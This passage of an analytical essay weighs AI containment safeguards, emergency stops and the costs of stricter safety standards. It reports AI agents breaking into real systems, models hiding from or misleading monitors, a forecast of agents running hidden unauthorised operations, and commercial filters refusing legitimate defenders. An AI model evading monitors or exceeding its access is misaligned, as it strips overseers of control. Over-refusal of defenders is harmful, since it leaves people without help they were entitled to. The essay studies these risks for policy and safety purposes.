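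That is for a single attempt. If 10,000 agents each try once, independently, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance that any succeeds, each attempt can have only about a one in a million chance of success. Getting past the barrier must then take roughly 45 years of skilled work if $\beta = 2$, and 45,000 years if $\beta = 1$.

These figures come from extending the curve far beyond the tasks METR used to fit it, and attempts by copies of the same model aren't really independent. Still, no team of testers could show that a piece of software would resist attack for that long. When many capable agents are running, a developer can't establish the strength of a software barrier by increasing the margin and testing harder.

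Other safeguards depend much less on the model's skill.

| Safeguard | How much it depends on the model's skill |
|---|---|
| A software sandbox connected to other systems | Heavily, because one undiscovered flaw may be enough |
| Monitoring by people or another AI | Heavily, because the model may be able to hide or mislead |
| Restricted permissions | Partly, because they limit the damage but usually rely on software |
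| An emergency stop | Partly, because someone or something has to notice the problem in time |
| No physical network connection | Much less, because the remaining routes involve people and equipment |
| Keeping passwords and private data off the machine | Very little, because a model can't pass on a secret it never had |

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can argue that a model has no way to cause severe harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or output channels. Unlike an argument that the model lacks the skill to cause harm, this one can still hold if the company has underestimated the model's capability, as long as the limits don't depend on that capability. Bengio and colleagues likewise recommend "least privilege" for AI agents, which means giving each agent only the access it needs for its task.

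Physical disconnection still leaves risks. People have to bring in software and take out results, and a persuasive model might influence anyone who reads its output. Someone may also plug a cable back in or misconfigure the system, as happened in the tests where Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Developers therefore have to check regularly that an isolated system is still isolated, which is far easier than proving that complicated software has no flaws.

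An emergency stop is useful mainly if detection is fast. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a faster stop would have made little difference without faster detection. A more capable model may also do more in 35 seconds, or find a way to avoid the monitoring.

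Strict isolation can make a capability test less accurate. A model without internet access can't look up documentation or install software, so it may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because of that lower score is relying on an underestimate caused by its own containment. The developer can reduce this problem by copying the software and documents that a test needs onto the isolated network. When it can't reproduce what an attacker would have, it should keep a larger elicitation factor in the margin.

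Developers can loosen containment in steps. A new model starts offline, with no real passwords or customer data, and the developer assumes it is as capable as the evidence allows. If thorough tests rule out the strongest possibilities, the developer can give it access to a few approved systems, and later to more. After further training or a major improvement in elicitation, the model goes back into isolation until new tests are complete. If the tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, the model stays there unless the developer has other good evidence that wider access is safe.

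## What would stricter standards cost, and who opposes them?

Safeguards can hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyze the attackers' commands and code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With GLM-5.2, investigators worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company's own machines.

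The attackers had no such trouble, because OpenAI had turned off its models' filters for the test. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they are attacked. Defenders can follow that advice only while somebody publishes capable models with few restrictions, and some stricter standards would prevent that.

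Suppose a share $q$ of the requests containing attack code come from attackers. Blocking them all is worthwhile if

$$qH > (1-q)B,$$

where $H$ is the harm from helping an attacker and $B$ is the benefit of helping a defender. If 1% of the requests are malicious, $H$ has to be more than 99 times $B$. Only harm that the attacker couldn't have done with another model counts towards $H$, and $B$ likewise excludes whatever a defender can get elsewhere. So a lot depends on who can switch models more easily. An attacker can prepare for months, while a company in the middle of an emergency can't.

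A developer that assumes its model is more capable than measured will probably filter more requests, and so refuse more defenders. It could vet defenders in advance, though a small organisation may not think of applying until after a break-in. Containing models during testing doesn't turn defenders away, and Hugging Face would have had no incident to investigate if OpenAI had kept its agents offline.

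### The price of delay

Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

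Delays could also harm patients. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Suppose AI eventually saves 10 million lives a year, and a six-week delay postpones all of that benefit. About 1.15 million people would then die whom AI could have saved. Even if we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 7,000.

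The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would also forbid many precautions, because they carry risks of their own. For example, a regulator that demands more tests of a new medicine protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. This is a good argument against any standard that considers only the dangers of AI, but it doesn't apply to the percentile rule, which weighs the drawbacks of too much protection against those of too little. Sunstein himself favoured special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

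### Slower safety research and less careful rivals

Alignment researchers need capable models to study, so restricting access to those models can slow their work. They will still get more done before models reach a given level of capability if the standard slows capability research more than it slows theirs. For example, if it halves the speed of capability research and slows safety research by a fifth, safety researchers will get $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ times as much done by then. If it slows both equally, they will get no more done, but governments and other companies will have had longer to prepare.

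Some safety researchers would welcome a slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company had a robust solution to the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and that slowing down would give everyone "more time and breathing room", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose the leading developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its closest rival would have a 3% chance if it were in front. A delay would halve the leader's risk to 0.5%, but there is a probability $r$ that the rival would overtake it. If only the developer in front creates a risk, the delay makes the world safer when

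$$0.5(1-r) + 3r < 1,$$

which means that $r$ has to be below 20%. If the leader is three months ahead, one six-week delay uses up half of that lead, and a second one uses up the rest.

A law that applied to every US company would remove this problem between US companies, but not between them and foreign competitors. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Such a law also wouldn't stop people from downloading foreign open-weight models.

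### Warnings that don't come true

Politicians may stop listening to developers that keep raising alarms. Axios reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability (*Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi, 2026).

Even well-founded warnings can look foolish afterwards. If a company issues ten independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is a 35% chance that none will. People who were told only "this model could be dangerous" will then reasonably conclude that the company exaggerates. They can judge it more fairly if it gives a probability and a date. After investigating the July attack, Cotra wrote that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company within six months. It should be clearer by the spring of 2027 whether she was right, although agents could have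 the ability without using it.

Her forecast would also test the view that dangerous capability is still distant. That view is already untenable for hacking, because AI agents have broken into a real company. The Axios article *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack requires an impractical amount of computing power, so it doesn't endanger anyone's data yet.

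In other areas, there is a better case that dangerous capabilities are still far off. AI agents have done badly at open-ended research, and in the laboratory trial with novices, models from mid-2025 provided no clear benefit. These results support applying different standards to different capabilities, rather than postponing all standards until the last dangerous capability arrives.

### Resilience instead of restrictions?

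In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in this sense.

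Kapoor and colleagues want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit the protection gained by restricting a few companies.

Resilience has an important advantage if developers underestimate their models. Hugging Face detected the attack, closed the flaws and replaced its stolen credentials without knowing which model was responsible, so its defences didn't depend on anyone having rated that model correctly. But organisations can be as slow to adopt defences as they are to adopt AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Money is available, at least. The OpenAI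 Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

The slow pace of organisational change doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who needs only a computer. Resilience also can't replace prevention for the worst outcomes, because a society can't recover from extinction.

If organisations do set the pace, delaying AI models may also do less harm than it seems. Suppose AI designs new drugs faster than hospitals can test them, so the drugs wait in a queue. Receiving the next batch of designs six weeks later may then not delay any cures. If there is no queue, patients wait the full six weeks longer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They would rather find ways to speed up drug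 trials.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that a precaution can make a failure worse if it only delays it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

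They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
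4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that we shouldn't make AI safer as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible. They don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as locking a door, since locks don't make burglars more powerful.

The first premise matters a great deal. Suppose AI passes through levels of increasing power, with the same chance of failure at each one. The units of damage from a failure equal the level number, so a failure at level 8 does eight units, and the first failure ends development. The table compares a world in which development stops safely after level 10 if nothing has failed by then with one in which it continues until a failure occurs.

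| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of failure by level 10 | Expected damage if development stops after level 10 | Expected damage if development never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 65% | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 100 |

If development never stops, failure is certain and better safety always increases the expected damage, consistent with the argument. If development can stop, a modest safety improvement still increases the expected damage, but a large one greatly reduces it. A developer with weak safeguards may therefore do harm by strengthening them only a little.

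Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, partly because every safeguard depends on fallible people and partly because near-perfect safety needs precise control, while causing damage doesn't. Using AI to improve safety may not help, since the same abilities can do harm, and even a brief period in which safety lags behind could be disastrous.

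Cappelen and colleagues' argument works best against measures that mainly make people confident enough to build more powerful AI. Stricter standards can work differently. A rule that blocks training until safeguards are ready limits how powerful AI becomes in the meantime, and containment limits the damage from a failure. They call the reply based on limiting damage "mitigation", and it rejects the second premise of their argument.

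Stricter standards could also prevent small failures that developers would learn from, as OpenAI did from the July attack. If a standard prevents small failures but not large ones, developers could have no warning before a large one. They can reduce this risk by deliberately provoking failures inside strong containment.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The legislation would let the government block training or releases, and would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

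Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". The wait applies only to research intended to improve the capabilities of future models, so safety researchers can start work immediately.

If a developer produced a new model every 90 days and needed each one to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

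David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small, customised models businesses use can't support them. For example, a $10 million audit would cost 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

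A legal exemption for small developers would answer much of this complaint. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and modify. Platformer reports that investors have also alleged regulatory capture and have called talk of a slowdown a threat to open-source development. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 lends some support to the concern about open source.

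Some people who want regulation are also suspicious of AI companies' role in it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the *New Republic*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic may well benefit from the rules it proposes. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), although one morning's price is weak evidence of why investors were buying. A company's financial interest in a rule is a good reason to have someone else write the details, but it isn't evidence of whether the rule would reduce the risk.

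The political obstacles are considerable. The leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may respond coldly to their proposals.

### A limit on how far AI can exceed people

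On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

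A limit of this kind needs a yardstick. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. For a text of $N$ tokens, if the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability $p_i$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

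A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

Loss has remained useful as many benchmarks have become too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

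Models with similar loss can differ a lot in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to Lorica. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If a rule had prohibited any loss lower than GPT-4o's, OpenAI could still have built o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, the limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

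A limit on pre-training perplexity could be easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

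According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train models. If someone then leaked those methods or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, because it would give people more time and companies could improve it later, but they would prefer one that also restricted new training methods.

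The same weakness affects any limit based on measured capability. Suppose developers must stop when a model's measured capability reaches $L$, but the measurement is too low by $u$. They will stop when its true capability is $L + u$. If $u$ is constant, regulators can correct for it by lowering the limit. But once companies benefit from low measurements, $u$ is likely to grow, and a correction based on old estimates of the error will be too small.

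Limits on computing power have a similar problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed those models.

Rules that don't depend on a capability score are less vulnerable to underestimation. Regulators can enforce a 60-day wait without knowing how capable a model is, as long as they can tell which models it covers. They can also check whether a training system is connected to the internet.

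### When does a stricter standard pay?

Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe under current standards, and let $f$ be the share of that risk that a stricter standard would remove. The standard may also add a risk $s$ by helping less careful rivals. If a catastrophe would cost $L$ lives and delay would cost $K$ lives, the standard is worthwhile when

$$(fp - s)L > K.$$

The examples below assume that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that AI would otherwise save 10 million lives a year. In each case the stricter standard removes a tenth of the original risk.

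| Chance of catastrophe now | Risk added by rivals | Delay | Expected lives saved, after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Six weeks | 6.8 million |
| 0.1% | None | Six weeks | −0.4 million |
| 0.1% | None | One day | 0.8 million |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | Six weeks | −9.2 million |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely, and that rivals will follow the same rules or stay behind, should accept long delays. Someone who thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely should reject a six-week delay but still want safeguards that add only a day, such as disconnecting a test system from the internet. Giving weight to future generations would make $L$ much larger and justify longer delays for smaller reductions in risk.

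A larger $L$ doesn't justify a standard that raises total risk by helping careless rivals. In the last example, the standard removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2, so it would make people less safe even if the delay did no harm. Anyone who expects that result should oppose the standard unless it also binds the rivals, however dangerous they think AI is.
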